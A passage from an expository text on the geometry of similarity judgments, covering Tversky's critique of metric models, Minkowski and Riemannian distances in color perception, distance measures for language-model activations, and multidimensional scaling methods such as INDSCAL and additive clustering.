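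Tversky and J. Wesley Hutchinson used this idea in 1986 to test whether similarity data could come from a map. In one set of ratings, covering 20 fruits and the word "fruit", "fruit" was the nearest neighbor of 18 of the 20. A flat map cannot reproduce that, because even with "fruit" in the middle, many of the fruits will be closer to one another than to the center.

The limit of five is less useful in spaces with more dimensions, where more points can surround a center. Tversky, Rinott and Newman, in *Nearest neighbor analysis of point processes*, therefore studied how often random points share a nearest neighbor. Their measure, centrality, counts how many items have each item as their nearest neighbor, then averages the squares of those counts. If every item is the nearest neighbor of exactly one other, centrality is 1. For large samples of random points in a space with a fixed number of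 dimensions, it stays below about 2. For the fruit, the count of 18 alone adds 18²/21, or about 15.4, to centrality.

Tversky and Hutchinson examined 100 datasets. Most perceptual sets stayed within the limit for random points, but many conceptual ones exceeded it, especially when they included a category name. This supports Tversky's view that maps suit colors and tones better than concepts. However, exceeding the limit does not show that people match features, because a bias toward one item could also cause it.

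### Where asymmetry could enter a language model

Straight-line distances between activations obey the metric axioms by construction. A model's answers about similarity can still be asymmetric, because it doesn't have to base them on those distances. Ku, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models*, argue more broadly that Tversky's critique is relevant to AI systems that represent information as vectors.

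Asymmetry can enter at the readout, the step that turns an activation into an output. A language model typically scores each possible next token by taking the scalar product of its last activation, x, with a stored list of numbers for that token, u. Rearranging the formula from classical scaling gives

x·u = ½|x|² + ½|u|² − ½d²

The score is the scalar product of two vectors, which combines the distance between them with a separate term for each vector, as in Nosofsky's bias model. A token with a long vector therefore has an advantage in every context. The score can also break the first axiom, because a point can score higher with another point than with itself. For example, the scalar product of (1, 0) with itself is 1, but with (3, 0) it is 3.

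The prompt can introduce asymmetry too, because a token's activation reflects only that token and those before it. If a prompt asks how similar North Korea is to China, the activations for "China" can reflect the earlier mention of North Korea, but not the other way around. Reversing the question changes the activations for both names. The two answers come from different pairs of points, so they can differ even if the model uses a symmetric distance.

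In *Investigating Context Effects in Similarity Judgements in Large Language Models*, Uprety, Liu and colleagues (2024) gave Tversky's 21 pairs of countries to eight models, including GPT-4 and several versions of Llama. They used three wordings and four settings of temperature, which controls the randomness of a model's answers, making 96 combinations of model, wording and temperature. They counted a combination as humanlike if similarity ratings were significantly higher with the less prominent country first, and if the difference disappeared when both orders were in one prompt.

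Nine of the 96 combinations met both conditions. About five would pass the first condition by chance at the study's 5 percent level, and the effect often disappeared when the temperature or wording changed. This is weak evidence for a humanlike asymmetry, and the models are now old. Ratings of countries are also a poor benchmark, because Aguilar and Medin found that people do not show the effect reliably either.

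Two later papers build asymmetry into a system instead of testing for it. *Tversky Neural Networks* (2025) turns the contrast model into a function that a network can learn. *Semantic Conditional Similarity (SCS)* (2026) compares two documents after removing what a third one covers. The comparison is symmetric between the two documents, but the result can change if one of them swaps roles with the third, because different material then remains.

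Models may also judge similarity in different respects from people. In *Cat, Rat, Meow* (2025), people and models chose which of two words was more similar to a third. People sometimes chose by association, pairing "cat" with "meow", while models more often chose by type, pairing "cat" with "rat". The examples are too few to establish a general difference. The study also compares the models' choices layer by layer. Each layer has its own table of distances, and these tables can all satisfy the axioms even when they differ on which word is closest.

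Nearest-neighbor counts are harder to interpret for activations than for human ratings. In a space with thousands of dimensions, random points can all be almost equally far apart. A point slightly closer to the center then tends to be slightly closer to the other points, which can be enough to make it a nearest neighbor of unusually many of them. Machine learning researchers call such a point a hub. The limit of 2 for centrality assumes many points relative to the number of dimensions, so it doesn't apply to a few dozen activations.

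Hubs can have another cause in a model's predictions, where *Prediction hubs are context-informed frequent tokens in LLMs* (2025) identifies them as common tokens that suit the context. According to the paper, researchers have developed many methods for reducing hubs but have rarely asked whether hubs are always a nuisance. If "fruit" were a hub among a model's activations for fruits, that might reflect the category, as in the human ratings, but it could also come from the number of dimensions or the word's frequency. Comparing "fruit" with equally common words that don't name the category, at the same layer and in the same sentence, would help separate these explanations.

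## Which distance should be measured?

The metric axioms leave many distances to choose from. Suppose two drawings of a circle with a line inside it differ by 3 units in the size of the circle and 4 units in the tilt of the line. Euclidean distance, measured along the straight line between the two points, is √(3² + 4²) = 5. City-block distance adds the two differences, as a taxi driver would on a grid of streets, and gives 7. Both belong to a family named after the mathematician Hermann Minkowski:

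d = ( Σ |xᵢ − yᵢ|^p )^(1/p)

Setting p to 1 gives city-block distance, and setting it to 2 gives Euclidean distance. As p grows, the larger difference counts for more, and the distance approaches that difference alone. When p is below 1, the formula violates the triangle inequality. With p = ½, for example, two items that differ by 1 on both dimensions are 4 apart, but a detour that changes one dimension at a time is only 2 long.

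Turning the axes leaves every Euclidean distance the same but can change city-block distances. If we turn the axes until one points from the first drawing to the second, the city-block distance drops from 7 to 5. City-block distance therefore makes sense only if particular axes, here size and tilt, matter to the person judging.

### When people add up the differences

In 1950 the psychologist Fred Attneave found that city-block distance suited people's judgments of certain geometric figures. Torgerson found that Euclidean distance suited colors. In *Perceptual separability and spatial models* (1968), Hyman and Well describe an explanation that Attneave, Torgerson and Shepard had all suggested. If two dimensions are easy to see separately, people may judge the difference on each and add the results. Otherwise they judge the overall difference at once.

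The psychologist Wendell Garner later called dimensions separable if people can attend to one and ignore the other, and integral if they cannot. He timed people as they sorted cards by one dimension. When the other dimension also varied from card to card, people sorted more slowly if the dimensions were integral, like the lightness and saturation of a single color. Their speed changed little if the dimensions were separable, like the size of a circle and the angle of a line inside it.

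Hyman and Well changed color from one kind to the other by splitting lightness and saturation between two patches. Some of their cards had a single red patch that varied in both. Others had two patches, one varying only in lightness and the other only in saturation. They also used Shepard's circles, each with one radius drawn in, and cards that split size and angle between two circles. Participants moved cards toward or away from a standard card to show how similar they were to it. Because the items formed an octagon, many sets of three made a right-angled triangle. If A and B differ by 3 in lightness alone, and B and C differ by 4 in saturation alone, then A and C should be judged 5 apart under Euclidean distance and 7 apart under city-block distance.

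The researchers also compared each person's judgments with the best flat Euclidean map of them. Their score is 0 for a perfectly Euclidean judge and 4 for a perfect city-block judge. These are the medians:

| Cards | First experiment (8 people) | Second experiment, same method (4 people) | Second experiment, fewer cards in view (12 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One color patch | 0.9 | 0.0 | 0.4 |
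| Two color patches | 4.0 | 3.4 | 2.7 |
| One circle | 3.9 | 3.8 | 1.6 |
| Two circles | 4.0 | 3.4 | 2.6 |

Separating lightness from saturation moved the judgments most of the way from Euclidean to city-block. But the first experiment was long, and one participant had numbered the four sizes and four angles and was counting the steps between them. Hyman and Well therefore used fewer sessions in the second experiment and showed 12 of the participants no more than three cards at a time. Their judgments were noisier and closer to Euclidean, although the difference between single patches and the other cards remained. A best-fitting p of 1.5 may therefore result from noise, or from people only partly adding up the differences, and need not describe a separate geometry.

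### A test for the whole family

A researcher who tries many values of p will always find a best one, even if no Minkowski distance is right. In 1968 Richard Beals, David Krantz and Tversky worked out conditions that judgments must satisfy for any of them to be right:

- Each dimension makes its own contribution, which depends only on how much the items differ on that dimension.
- The contributions add up, and the total determines the dissimilarity.
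- Distances add along a straight line. If b lies on the line between a and c, the distance from a to c is the distance from a to b plus the distance from b to c. This is segmental additivity.

Segmental additivity requires distances along a line to add up, so researchers who assume it can no longer make dissimilarities satisfy the triangle inequality by adding a constant to each one. Adding 1 to distances of 1, 1 and 2 along a line gives 2, 2 and 3, but 2 + 2 is 4.

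Together, the conditions allow a test that needs only the order of the judgments. Suppose items vary in two dimensions, with A at (0, 0), B at (1, 1), C at (2, 2) and D at (2, 0). B is on the straight line from A to C, so the distance from A to C is AB + BC. The route through D cannot be shorter, so AD and DC cannot both be smaller than AB and BC. AD and DC each change one dimension by two steps, while AB and BC each change both dimensions by one step. If people give extra weight to an exact match on one dimension, they may judge AD and DC to be the smaller differences.

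Tversky and Gati (1982), in *Similarity, separability, and the triangle inequality*, predicted this effect for separable dimensions and found it with house plants, parallelograms, schematic faces and histograms. It appeared in ratings, classification, inference and recognition errors, and its size depended on how separable the dimensions were. They concluded that the triangle inequality and segmental additivity cannot both hold for separable attributes. So city-block distance is only an approximation, even for the items it was meant to suit. We cannot tell from this result which of the two conditions to give up.

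City-block maps are also hard to fit. Arabie (1991), in *Was Euclid an Unnecessarily Sophisticated Psychologist?*, reviewed the methods and what newer algorithms implied for analyses that had seemed straightforward. If two neighboring points on a line are in the wrong order, a program that makes small moves has to push one through the other. Placing them at the same spot may fit the data worse than the wrong order did, so the program stops before it gets there. On a flat Euclidean map, a point can go around. City-block distance adds up differences along separate axes, so each axis has the same problem as a line. Fourteen items have about 44 billion possible orders on a line, counting each order and its reverse as one. A poor city-block fit can therefore mean that the program missed the best map.

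A good fit can be ambiguous too. On a flat map, someone who adds the differences along two axes produces the same distances as someone who notices only the larger difference along two other axes, rotated 45 degrees from the first. For example, if two items differ by 3 on one axis and 4 on the other, their city-block distance is 7. The rotated axes correspond to the sum and difference of these numbers, 7 and 1, and the larger is also 7.

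### Color differences that do not add up

Segmental additivity also matters in curved spaces. In a Riemannian space, the length of a small step can vary with position and direction. The distance between two points is the length of the shortest path between them, so distances along that path add up. Hermann von Helmholtz treated color as a space of this kind. If he were right, researchers could predict large color differences by adding up the smallest differences people can see.

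In 2022 Roxana Bujack and her colleagues reported that people judge a large difference in color to be smaller than the sum of the small differences that make it up. They call this effect diminishing returns. In *Proximity matters*, a commentary published with their work, Brainard explains that no Riemannian space can accommodate it. The distance from black to gray plus the distance from gray to white is greater than the distance from black to white. The triangle inequality allows this, but in a Riemannian space the two distances should add up exactly to the whole, because gray is supposed to lie on the shortest path.

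Diminishing returns would occur if people judged differences along straight lines that cut across a curve. On a quarter of a circle with a radius of 1, each half of the arc is 0.79 long and the whole arc is 1.57. Straight lines between the same points measure 0.77 for each half but only 1.41 for the whole, which is less than the two halves combined. A Riemannian distance excludes these straight lines because it includes only paths that stay within the space.

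Bujack's team showed people three grays in a row and asked which of the outer two differed more from the middle one. They collected at least 200 answers for each of 320 triads and compared two statistical models of the answers. The first placed the grays on a line with any spacing, so distances had to add up. The second could also shrink large distances, and it was better at predicting answers the researchers had held back.

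The evidence for shrinking comes from how often people disagree or make mistakes. Shrinking every distance by the same increasing curve cannot change which of two distances is larger, but it can make the choice harder, as when differences of 25 and 30 seem more alike than differences of 5 and 10. People would also make more mistakes if they judged large differences less precisely. Standard difference scaling assumes equal precision throughout, as *Using simulation to disambiguate transducer and noise* (2026) points out. Li and Nagai (2024), in *Increasing magnitude of color differences amplifies category effects*, scaled small and large differences in hue separately and estimated the noise at 0.03 for small differences and 0.09 for large ones. This doesn't settle the question, because their model did not include shrinking, which would therefore look like extra noise. An independent measure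 of precision would help to separate the two explanations.

Brainard raises two other concerns. Bujack's team assumed that the shortest path from one gray to another contains only grays. If a shorter path existed, the sum along the gray line would be too large even in a Riemannian space. The team also pooled answers from many people online, and the pooled data might break a rule that each person's judgments obey.

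Follow-up studies support the effect, though its strength varies. *Toward the validation of crowdsourced experiments for lightness perception* (Stark, Turton and colleagues, 2024) repeated the experiment on a calibrated screen and analyzed data from 33 people. A model that spaced the grays freely predicted 65.1 percent of the answers, and one that also shrank large differences predicted 66.4 percent. This gain just missed the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.061). *Maximum likelihood estimation of difference scaling functions for suprathreshold judgments* (Teti, Turton and colleagues, 2022) reanalyzed another group's judgments of patches in more complex scenes and found a gain of about 19 percentage points.

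In *Diminishing Returns in Perceptual Color Space*, Stark, Turton and Bujack examined whether the effect extends beyond gray. They tested 755 people on two lines of colors, one from green to pink and one from blue to orange. The effect appeared on both lines, but the curve that fit one predicted answers about the other less well. If this holds more widely, no single formula can convert Riemannian distances into judged differences, because the amount of shrinking depends on the colors. These experiments, too, assume equal precision.

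People may also judge large differences in a different way from small ones. Li and Nagai found that sensitivity to large differences peaked near four of six boundaries between color categories, such as green and blue, and that the peaks were weaker for small differences. If people use categories only when colors are far apart, small steps need not add up to the large difference.

Riemannian geometry may still describe small differences well. Hong, Bouhassira and colleagues (2026), in *Comprehensive characterization of human color discrimination thresholds*, gave eight people 12,000 trials each and found that the barely visible differences around a color form an ellipse. The ellipses change smoothly from color to color, as they would in a Riemannian space. They say researchers can now test whether adding up these small differences predicts large ones, and that it may not. Koenderink, van Doorn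 and colleagues (2026), in *An empirical three-dimensional metric field for color space*, measured differences about ten times as large and suggest that adding them along shortest paths could predict larger ones "to some extent", but they did not test this against judgments of larger differences.

In *The Geometry of Color in the Light of a Non-Riemannian Space*, Bujack, Stark and colleagues (2025) define hue, saturation and lightness from a distance with diminishing returns, so distance can still be used without Riemannian geometry. Their neutral axis consists of the color closest to black at each level of lightness.

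### Angles and coordinates in activation space

Interpretability researchers face a similar choice, although they can calculate each distance exactly. Many use cosine similarity, the scalar product of two activations divided by the product of their lengths. It depends only on the angle between the activations, and is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. Subtracting it from 1 gives a dissimilarity, but not a distance, because the result can break the triangle inequality. For directions at 0, 45 and 90 degrees, the dissimilarity is about 0.293 for each neighboring pair and 1 for the outer pair, which is more than 0.293 + 0.293.

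The angle itself is a distance, with two 45° steps adding up to 90°. So is the straight-line distance after scaling each activation to length 1, which equals √(2 − 2 × cosine similarity). Both measures put pairs in the same order as cosine dissimilarity, so nonmetric MDS treats all three alike. Classical scaling treats them differently because it squares its input, and cosine dissimilarity is already half of a squared distance.

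A few large coordinates can dominate cosine similarity. The activations (50, 1, 0) and (50, 0, 1) have a similarity of 0.9996, although they share only the first coordinate. If that coordinate also varies widely, its sign can decide the result: (50, 1, 0) and (−50, 1, 0) have a similarity of −0.999. A large coordinate can also dominate straight-line distance, which is 100 for the second pair. In 2021 William Timkey and Marten van Schijndel reported that one to three coordinates often dominated such measures in language models, and that these were not the coordinates that mattered most to the models' behavior.

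Subtracting the average activation removes a large value that all activations share. Whitening also rescales the space so that activations vary equally in every direction. A difference of 10 in a direction where 10 is typical then counts as much as a difference of 1 where 1 is typical. This prevents a few directions from dominating the distance, but it magnifies directions that contain mostly noise.

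Whitening can even erase the shape the researcher is looking for. If there is one activation for each of the 12 months, the 12 points normally vary in 11 directions, even in a space with thousands of dimensions. Whitening with only these points makes the variation equal in all 11 directions, which puts every month at the same distance from every other, so a circle disappears. The researcher therefore has to estimate the typical variation from a much larger and more varied collection of text.

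### Distances that follow the output

The model's readout suggests another way to weight the directions. If the last activation is (1, 2) and a token's stored list is (3, 1), their scalar product gives the token a score of 5. If we double the first coordinate of every activation and halve it in every token's list, the activation becomes (2, 2), the list becomes (1.5, 1), and the score is still 5. The model would give the same output for every text, but activations that differ only in the first coordinate would be twice as far apart. The output alone therefore cannot justify using ordinary Euclidean distance.

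In 2023 Kiho Park, Yo Joong Choe and Victor Veitch proposed an inner product (a generalized dot product) that takes account of this freedom. It uses the covariance of the token lists, which records how their coordinates vary together across the vocabulary. The distance it gives between two last-layer activations is the standard deviation, across the vocabulary, of the change in each token's score from one activation to the other. Doubling one coordinate and halving the other, as above, leaves this distance the same. If every score rises by the same amount, the distance is zero, as it should be, because the model's probabilities do not change.

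This distance gives rare tokens, even those with almost no chance of coming next, as much weight as common ones. The argument also applies only to the last layer, because earlier activations pass through further layers that can magnify some differences and discard others.

### Following the curve

All these measures allow shortcuts through parts of activation space that the concept may never occupy. If the values of a concept lie on a curve or surface, called a representation manifold, a researcher can instead use the on-manifold distance, which is the length of the shortest path along it. *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models* (Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley, 2025) proposes that cosine similarity encodes these shortest paths.

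They describe a concept as a set of values with distances between them, such as dates separated by days. They assume that each value has its own direction in activation space, and that nearby values have nearby directions. They also assume that, for values a small distance d apart, cosine similarity falls smoothly with d²:

cosine similarity ≈ 1 − c·d²

Substituting this into the formula for straight-line distance gives √(2c)·d, so short steps on the manifold are proportional to short steps between values. A path is a chain of short steps, so its length on the manifold is √(2c) times its length in the concept. The proof does not depend on how cosine similarity behaves at large distances.

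Here is the result for a curve on which cosine similarity is exp(−d²), so that c is 1:

| Distance between values | Cosine similarity | Straight-line distance | Path length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.990 | 0.141 | 0.141 |
| 0.5 | 0.779 | 0.665 | 0.707 |
| 1 | 0.368 | 1.124 | 1.414 |
| 2 | 0.018 | 1.401 | 2.828 |

The straight-line distance shows diminishing returns, while the path length keeps growing in proportion to the distance between values.

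The assumption about short distances excludes Shepard's exponential. If cosine similarity were exp(−d), dividing a distance of d = 1 into 100 steps would give a path length of 14, and 10,000 steps would give 141, so the length would depend on how closely the researcher spaced the items. The exclusion matters because Karkada and colleagues found a nearly exponential fall-off in the word counts for the months of the year.

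Modell and colleagues tested the idea on dates and colors in an OpenAI text-embedding model, which turns a whole text into one list of numbers, and on years in the activations of GPT-2 small, an early language model. They estimated path lengths by linking each point to its nearest neighbors and finding the shortest route through the links. For dates, cosine similarity stopped tracking the number of days between them at large distances, but path length still had a correlation of 0.97 with that number. The evidence for colors was weaker.

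The years from 1900 to 1999 lay along the curve in almost perfect order, but recent years were farther apart than earlier ones. The researchers then replaced each year with the logarithm of 2019 minus the year, because GPT-2 came out in 2019. On this scale, the 1990s span about 4.6 times the distance of the first decade of the century, and the correlation rose to 0.99. They chose this scale after calendar years had failed to match the spacing, so the improvement is weaker evidence than a successful prediction would be. A later model could provide a new test, since it should spread out the years just before its own release.

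The estimates also depend on how researchers prepare the data. For the text embeddings, path lengths matched a simple calendar or color wheel only after PCA had reduced the points to a few dimensions, and the discarded dimensions often contained clear structure. A single false link between two parts of a curve can also create a shortcut that distorts many path lengths. Modell and colleagues say that researchers often have to remove such links by hand. If researchers are looking for a particular shape when they do this, their choice of which links to remove may help produce it.

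### Evidence for one distance over another

If several measures put almost all the pairs in the same order, nonmetric MDS will give nearly the same map for each, so the choice makes little difference. When the orders differ, agreement with a calendar or a color wheel shows which measure best matches that human scale, but not which differences affect the model.

To test which distance is right, a researcher can look for two pairs of activations that are equally far apart by one measure but not by another. The researcher then replaces one activation in each pair with the other while the model runs, and measures how much the output changes. If straight-line distance is right, pairs with equal straight-line distances should produce similar changes. Researchers have begun to compare on-manifold distances with model behavior in related ways.

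The color experiments suggest a further test. A researcher can measure how much the output changes from January to February, from February to March, and directly from January to March. If the changes behave like lengths along a path, the first two should add up to the third. If the third is consistently smaller than their sum, a distance with shortcuts or saturation may fit better. The result could depend on how the researcher measures a change in output, because probabilities cannot rise above 1 and so can saturate on their own. The researcher should therefore choose that measure before comparing the distances, and check the result on other months and sentences.

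## How many dimensions are there, and do the axes mean anything?

The researcher chooses the number of dimensions, usually by running the scaling program with one dimension, then two, then three, and picking one of the resulting maps. Each extra dimension lets the program lower the stress further, so picking the map with the lowest stress would always favor more dimensions.

### Choosing the number

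Many researchers plot stress against the number of dimensions. If the items vary in two dimensions, stress should fall steeply from one dimension to two and only slightly after that, leaving a bend called the elbow. Noise blurs the elbow because later dimensions can fit the noise. Isaac and Poor (1974), in *On the Determination of Appropriate Dimensionality in Data with Error*, made artificial data with one, two or three true dimensions and added errors to the distances. They concluded that neither stress nor the elbow was good enough to identify the true number. Rothkopf's Morse code data show the same problem. Spence (1983), in *Monte Carlo Simulation Studies*, found no clear elbow in them.

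Researchers can also compare a map's stress with the stress the program gets from random numbers. Spence suggests that a map may be of little use if its stress is close to the random value, and that a stress a third or half as large justifies much more confidence. But researchers can't use this comparison to choose the number of dimensions, because data with any real structure will have lower stress than random numbers in two dimensions, in three, and even in more dimensions than the items really have. Isaac and Poor proposed choosing the number at which the gap is widest. That often worked in their own small simulation but frequently gave the wrong answer for data that Spence had simulated.

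Spence and a colleague later wrote a program that compares the full series of stress values with simulations in which the number of dimensions and the amount of error are known. For the Morse code data, the closest match was a simulation with two dimensions and moderate error. Shepard had already chosen two dimensions because he could interpret them.

Interpreting dimensions is risky because people are good at finding names for patterns. A dimension can also be easy to name without being a separate property of the items. In the horseshoe of legislators, the second axis separates centrists from extremists, but that distinction already follows from each legislator's left-right position.

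### Maps of pure noise

Around 1970, several researchers gave nonmetric programs nothing but random numbers. Borg (2020), in *Data Fit (Stress) vs. Model Fit (Recovery) in Multidimensional Scaling*, repeated the exercise with modern software, using 1,000 random tables for each number of items. These are the results for flat maps:

| Items | Average stress | Stress of the best-fitting 5 percent |
|---|---|---|
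| 6 | 0.060 | 0.003 or less |
| 10 | 0.190 | 0.153 or less |
| 15 | 0.260 | 0.237 or less |
| 20 | 0.298 | 0.283 or less |
| 30 | 0.338 | 0.330 or less |
| 50 | 0.370 | 0.367 or less |

A map of six items built from random data has, on average, a stress below 0.10, which counts as excellent under a rule of thumb that Borg quotes. The ranking hardly constrains such a map because there are only 15 distances to put in order.

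The table also helps in judging two earlier maps. Ekman's 14 colors had a stress of about 0.03, compared with about 0.25 for random numbers. The 36 Morse signals had a stress of 0.18, about half the value for random numbers.

High stress can be misleading too. Borg created flat maps, added errors to their distances, and checked how well MDS recovered the originals. To compare two maps, he rotated, reflected and rescaled one to fit the other as closely as possible (Procrustes alignment), then correlated their coordinates. With 20 points and errors that varied almost as much as the distances, a metric version of MDS had an average stress of 0.18. Many researchers would reject a map with that much stress, but the coordinates had an average correlation of 0.92 with the originals, compared with about 0.3 for pairs of unrelated random maps. Beyond about ten points, adding more raised the stress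 but improved the recovery, because the errors increasingly canceled out.

Spence recommends at least six items for each dimension, and Borg cites an older rule of more than four. The 12 months just meet the stricter rule for a two-dimensional map, but the 7 weekdays are too few for either. Low stress in a nonmetric map of the weekdays is therefore little evidence that they form a circle.

Most plots of activations come from PCA, which starts with known coordinates and so avoids the extra freedom of fitting only a ranking. But its results also need a comparison with noise. Seven points vary in at most six directions. If they are random points in a space with thousands of dimensions, each direction accounts for about a sixth of the variation, so the first two account for a third or slightly more. For 12 random points, the first two account for about 18 percent.

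The order of the points is better evidence than the share of variation. Seven points can go around a circle in 360 different orders, if we ignore the direction and the starting point, so random points have a 1 in 360 chance of matching the order of the days of the week. For the 12 months, the chance is about 1 in 20 million.

Those odds apply to a single plot. Someone who examines 10 pairs of components at each of 30 layers sees 300 plots. If these were independent, the chance that at least one showed randomly placed weekdays in the right order would be 57 percent. Neighboring layers have similar activations, so the true chance is lower, but researchers should still report how many plots they examined. The months would remain convincing even after this search. Using more sentences locates each weekday more precisely, but it helps less than it seems because there are still only seven weekdays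 to order.

### How differences between people fix the axes

Even with the right number of dimensions, the rotation of a Euclidean map is still undetermined. Suppose red, green, yellow and blue lie at (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1). One axis runs from red to green and the other from yellow to blue. If we rotate the axes by 45 degrees, they run from orange to blue-green and from yellow-green to purple, and we can't tell from the similarity judgments which pair to use.

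In 1970 Douglas Carroll and Jih-Jie Chang published a method that uses differences between people to find the axes. Most researchers had averaged everyone's judgments and treated the differences as random (Heiser, 2016). Averaging can create dimensions. If half the participants notice only the size of a drawing and the others notice only its tilt, the averaged map has two dimensions, although nobody used more than one.

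Carroll and Chang's method is called INDSCAL, for individual differences scaling. It places the items on one shared map but gives each person a weight for each axis. For person i, the distance between items j and k is

dᵢⱼₖ = √( Σₜ wᵢₜ (xⱼₜ − xₖₜ)² )

Here xⱼₜ is the position of item j on axis t, and wᵢₜ is the weight that person i gives to that axis. A weight of zero means the person ignores the axis.

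In the example, red and green are 2 apart for someone who gives both axes a weight of 1, and so are yellow and blue. If another person gives the red–green axis a weight of 0.25, red and green are only 1 apart, while yellow and blue are still 2 apart. The turned axes can't reproduce this. Red and green differ by 1.41 on each of them, and so do yellow and blue, so the two pairs stay equally far apart whatever the weights, and only the original axes can account for both people's distances.

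The method therefore needs people who differ. If everyone weights two axes in the same proportion, those axes can still turn freely.

To estimate the positions and weights, Carroll and Chang double-centered each person's table to get scalar products:

bᵢⱼₖ = Σₜ wᵢₜ xⱼₜ xₖₜ

The positions appear twice in each term, which makes them hard to solve for directly. Carroll and Chang treated the two appearances as separate lists. With the weights and one list held fixed, ordinary linear regression gives the other list. The program updates the weights and the two lists in turn until they stop changing. Because each table is symmetric, the two lists should end up the same.

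Heiser points out that C. B. Horan had proposed the weighted distances earlier, in a paper submitted in 1964. But Horan did not estimate the weights, and he found the shared map by averaging the scalar products, which left its rotation undetermined.

### Red–green weights

R Documentation's *Helm's color data* describes Carl Helm's data from ten people with normal color vision and four with varying degrees of red–green deficiency. The normal observers produced very similar maps. Helm reported that the red–green axis was shorter for the color-deficient observers, which in INDSCAL's terms means a lower weight on that axis. *Multidimensional scaling of subjective colors by color-blind observers* reports the same compression in five red–green-deficient people who judged the flicker-induced colors.

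People with normal color vision differ in a similar way, though much less. When Bonnardel and colleagues compared the answers of their 77 students, the main pattern was agreement. The next largest pattern accounted for only 4 percent of the variation for vivid colors and 2 percent for pale ones, and the researchers interpreted it as differences in how much people weighted the axes of color space. Students' scores on this pattern for the two sets of colors correlated at 0.55, so it was not just noise. Earlier studies had found that men gave less weight to the red–green axis than women did, but this one did not.

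These results identify red–green as a direction along which people differ, which Ekman's averaged ratings could not show. They don't establish that someone with normal vision compares colors by first judging their redness or greenness, because the differences could begin in the cone cells, before any comparison.

INDSCAL can also return more dimensions than expected. Chang and Carroll (1980), in *Three are Not Enough*, asked 45 people with normal or deficient color vision to rate all 325 pairs of 26 Munsell colors. With three dimensions they got the usual axes of lightness, red–green and yellow–blue. But they needed seven to account fully for the ratings, and three of the four extra dimensions were "folded" versions of those axes. Folded lightness, for example, put very light and very dark colors at one end and medium ones at the other. The seventh dimension separated brilliant yellows and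 oranges from the other colors, and Chang and Carroll thought it might be an artifact.

Chang and Carroll speculated that some of the extra dimensions came from unusual receptors in the color-deficient observers. Another possible explanation is the fall-off function, because a folded axis has the same form as the second wave in a horseshoe, which appears when judged differences level off at large distances. Helm, who also found extra dimensions for color-deficient people, thought they arose because these observers underestimated large differences, especially between red and green. Still, the extra dimensions contain information about the observers. Chang and Carroll could separate all five types of color vision using people's weights on the red–green and folded yellow–blue axes.

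### Spaces, trees and clusters

Some similarity data may not come from dimensions. Suppose that cat and dog are 1 apart, trout and salmon are 1 apart, and each mammal is 2 from each fish. A tree represents this easily, with a trunk that splits into mammals and fish and branches that each split again. A flat map can't represent it, because both fish must lie on the line halfway between cat and dog to be equally far from them. If the fish are also 2 from each mammal, they must either share a point or lie on opposite sides, 3.87 apart, instead of 1 apart.

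A third dimension solves the problem for four animals, but larger trees of this kind need more. *Multidimensional Scaling* (Carroll and Arabie, 1980) cites a proof by Holman that n items with such distances need n − 1 Euclidean dimensions. A map of 20 animals would therefore need 19 axes, even though a single tree describes them. If each new item seems to require a new dimension, the model may be the wrong kind for the data.

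Trees have the opposite limitation. They contain no loops, so a tree of the hues must cut the color circle somewhere and put two similar colors on different branches. An item also can't belong to two groups unless one group contains the other. A whale is similar to a dog as a mammal and to a shark as a sea animal, but a tree has to group it with one or the other.

Shepard and Phipps Arabie allowed overlapping groups in a method called additive clustering. The similarity of items i and j is approximately

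sᵢⱼ = Σᵣ wᵣ pᵢᵣ pⱼᵣ

plus a constant. Here pᵢᵣ is 1 if item i belongs to cluster r and 0 if it does not, and wᵣ is the weight of the cluster. If mammals have a weight of 0.5 and sea animals 0.3, then whale and dog get 0.5, whale and shark get 0.3, and dog and shark get nothing beyond the constant. Carroll and Arabie note that this is a symmetric special case of Tversky's contrast model, with the clusters as features.

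In *Multidimensional Scaling, Tree-Fitting, and Clustering* (1980), Shepard argued that maps, trees and clusters can reveal complementary aspects of the same data. A map shows gradual variation, and outlines drawn on it can show which items form groups. Carroll and Sandra Pruzansky fitted a tree and a set of dimensions at the same time. According to Carroll and Arabie, this gave very good results for similarities between kinship terms.

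Shepard's position is reasonable as advice about describing data, but the models still make different predictions. If items form a tree, an intermediate item should be hard to find. If they vary along a continuous dimension, a new item intermediate to two old ones should fall between them on the map.

### Forty-nine dimensions with names

In additive clustering, an object either belongs to a cluster or doesn't. Martin Hebart and colleagues used a graded version for everyday objects in *Revealing the Multidimensional Mental Representations of Natural Objects Underlying Human Similarity Judgements* (2020). They showed online participants three photographs at a time and asked which object was the odd one out. They collected answers for 1.46 million of the about 1.06 billion possible triplets of 1,854 objects.

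Their model gives each object a number, zero or higher, on each dimension. The similarity of two objects is the scalar product of their lists, so objects are similar if they both score high on the same dimensions. The model assumes that people tend to keep the most similar pair together and reject the third object. If the three pairs have similarities s₁, s₂ and s₃, the probability of keeping the first pair is

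exp(s₁) / (exp(s₁) + exp(s₂) + exp(s₃))

The model is fitted with a penalty proportional to the sum of all the scores. This keeps most scores near zero, a property known as sparsity, and it also fixes the axes. Suppose two objects have scores of (1, 0) and (0, 1). Turning the axes by 45 degrees could change these to (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71). The scalar products stay the same, but the second object now has a negative score, which the model doesn't allow, and the sum of the first object's scores rises from 1 to 1.41, which increases the penalty.

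The program started with 90 dimensions and kept 49. People could name most of them by looking at the objects with the highest scores, using names such as animals, food, metal things and round things. The model predicted 64.6 percent of new choices, compared with 33.3 percent for guessing. Because people disagree with one another, the researchers estimated that no model could exceed about 67 percent.

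The count of 49 depends on the strength of the penalty and the amount of data, so it is not a fixed property of the mind. When Hebart's group later analyzed 4.7 million human choices, they kept 66 dimensions. More data can support finer distinctions. The penalty also favors dimensions that apply strongly to a few objects, which are the easiest kind to name.

The axes also lack the kind of support that INDSCAL provides. *The shape of individual differences in judgment* (2026) points out that methods of this type combine the choices of about 10,000 people into a single set of dimensions and leave individual differences for later work. Finding that people differ mainly in how much weight they give these particular dimensions would be separate evidence for the axes.

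In 2025, Changde Du and colleagues applied the method to AI models in *Human-like Object Concept Representations Emerge Naturally in Multimodal Large Language Models*. They collected 4.7 million odd-one-out choices from a language model and a model that also accepts images. The result was again 66 dimensions, most of which they could interpret. Similar counts are weak evidence that people and models use the same dimensions, since the method influences the count. Comparing the dimensions one by one and checking whether they predict the same choices is more informative.

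### Splitting activations into features

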